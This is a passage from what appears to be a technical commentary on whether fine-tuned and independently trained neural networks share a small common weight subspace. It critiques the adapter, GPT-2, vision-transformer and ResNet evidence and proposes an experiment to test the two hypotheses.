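| 50 Mistral-7B adapters | 73.7 | 55.8 |
| 250 Mistral-7B adapters | 73.7 | 71.9 |
| 450 Mistral-7B adapters | 73.7 | 72.3 |

The adapters are LoRA corrections to one language model, scored by word overlap with reference answers. When Kaushik and colleagues rebuilt adapters from the leftover directions instead of the common ones, performance was far worse, so the choice of directions matters. But a subspace found from 50 adapters was clearly not enough for new tasks, so the common directions must be fairly numerous or hard to estimate.

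Most of these collections can't show whether independent training runs converge on the same solution. All the Mistral adapters modify one base model, and the Llama and Flan-T5 collections also consist of fine-tuned models. The published list of GPT-2 models includes dozens from one contributor, with names that differ mainly in the software project they mention. The vision transformers came unfiltered from a public repository, where many models probably derive from the same few.

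For fully fine-tuned models, the method makes this problem worse. It subtracts an average for each feature rather than the base model's whole weight matrix, so much of the shared base remains in the data. The directions it finds will tend to look universal no matter how much the fine-tuning tasks differ.

The nine ResNet-50 networks trained from scratch are a better test. They lose only three points when rebuilt from a shared subspace, which is interesting because independent networks number their neurons arbitrarily and have no obvious reason to share directions. The method may keep so many directions that almost any network would fit, or it may find regularities in dimensions with a fixed order, such as positions within an image filter. Rebuilding the same networks from an equally large subspace of shuffled weights would help distinguish these explanations. Kaushik and colleagues rate this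 collection as poorly suited to estimating a subspace.

Successful training runs can change the weights in different directions even when they start from the same model. Nikolich, Kiselev and colleagues, in *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training*, trained one model on the same data with six different losses. Three changed the weights in almost the same direction, with cosines of at least 0.97. Direct preference optimisation, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers, produced an orthogonal change and the best accuracy, 93.5% on GSM8K compared with 87% to 88%. This is evidence against the idea that successful training always makes much the same change. The changes could still share a common subspace, because a subspace with several dimensions has room for orthogonal directions.

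The evidence supports the claim that models with a common ancestor differ along relatively few directions. This is weaker than Numendil's first hypothesis, that well-trained transformers occupy the same small subspace whatever their task. The independently trained ResNets don't settle that hypothesis, because they aren't transformers and they all classify images. Models that share a subspace can also be far apart, just as two points on a plane can be. The second hypothesis, that most training steps go into reaching the common region, remains untested because Kaushik and colleagues compared finished models, not their training paths.

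One could test this directly by training the same transformer architecture on text, on brackets and on images, from several random starts each, and correcting for the arbitrary order of neurons. If the first hypothesis is right, the directions common to the text and bracket networks should also capture the image networks, much better than they capture shuffled weights. If the second hypothesis is also right, a new network that starts at a random point in that subspace should learn a fourth task in far fewer steps than one that starts outside it.
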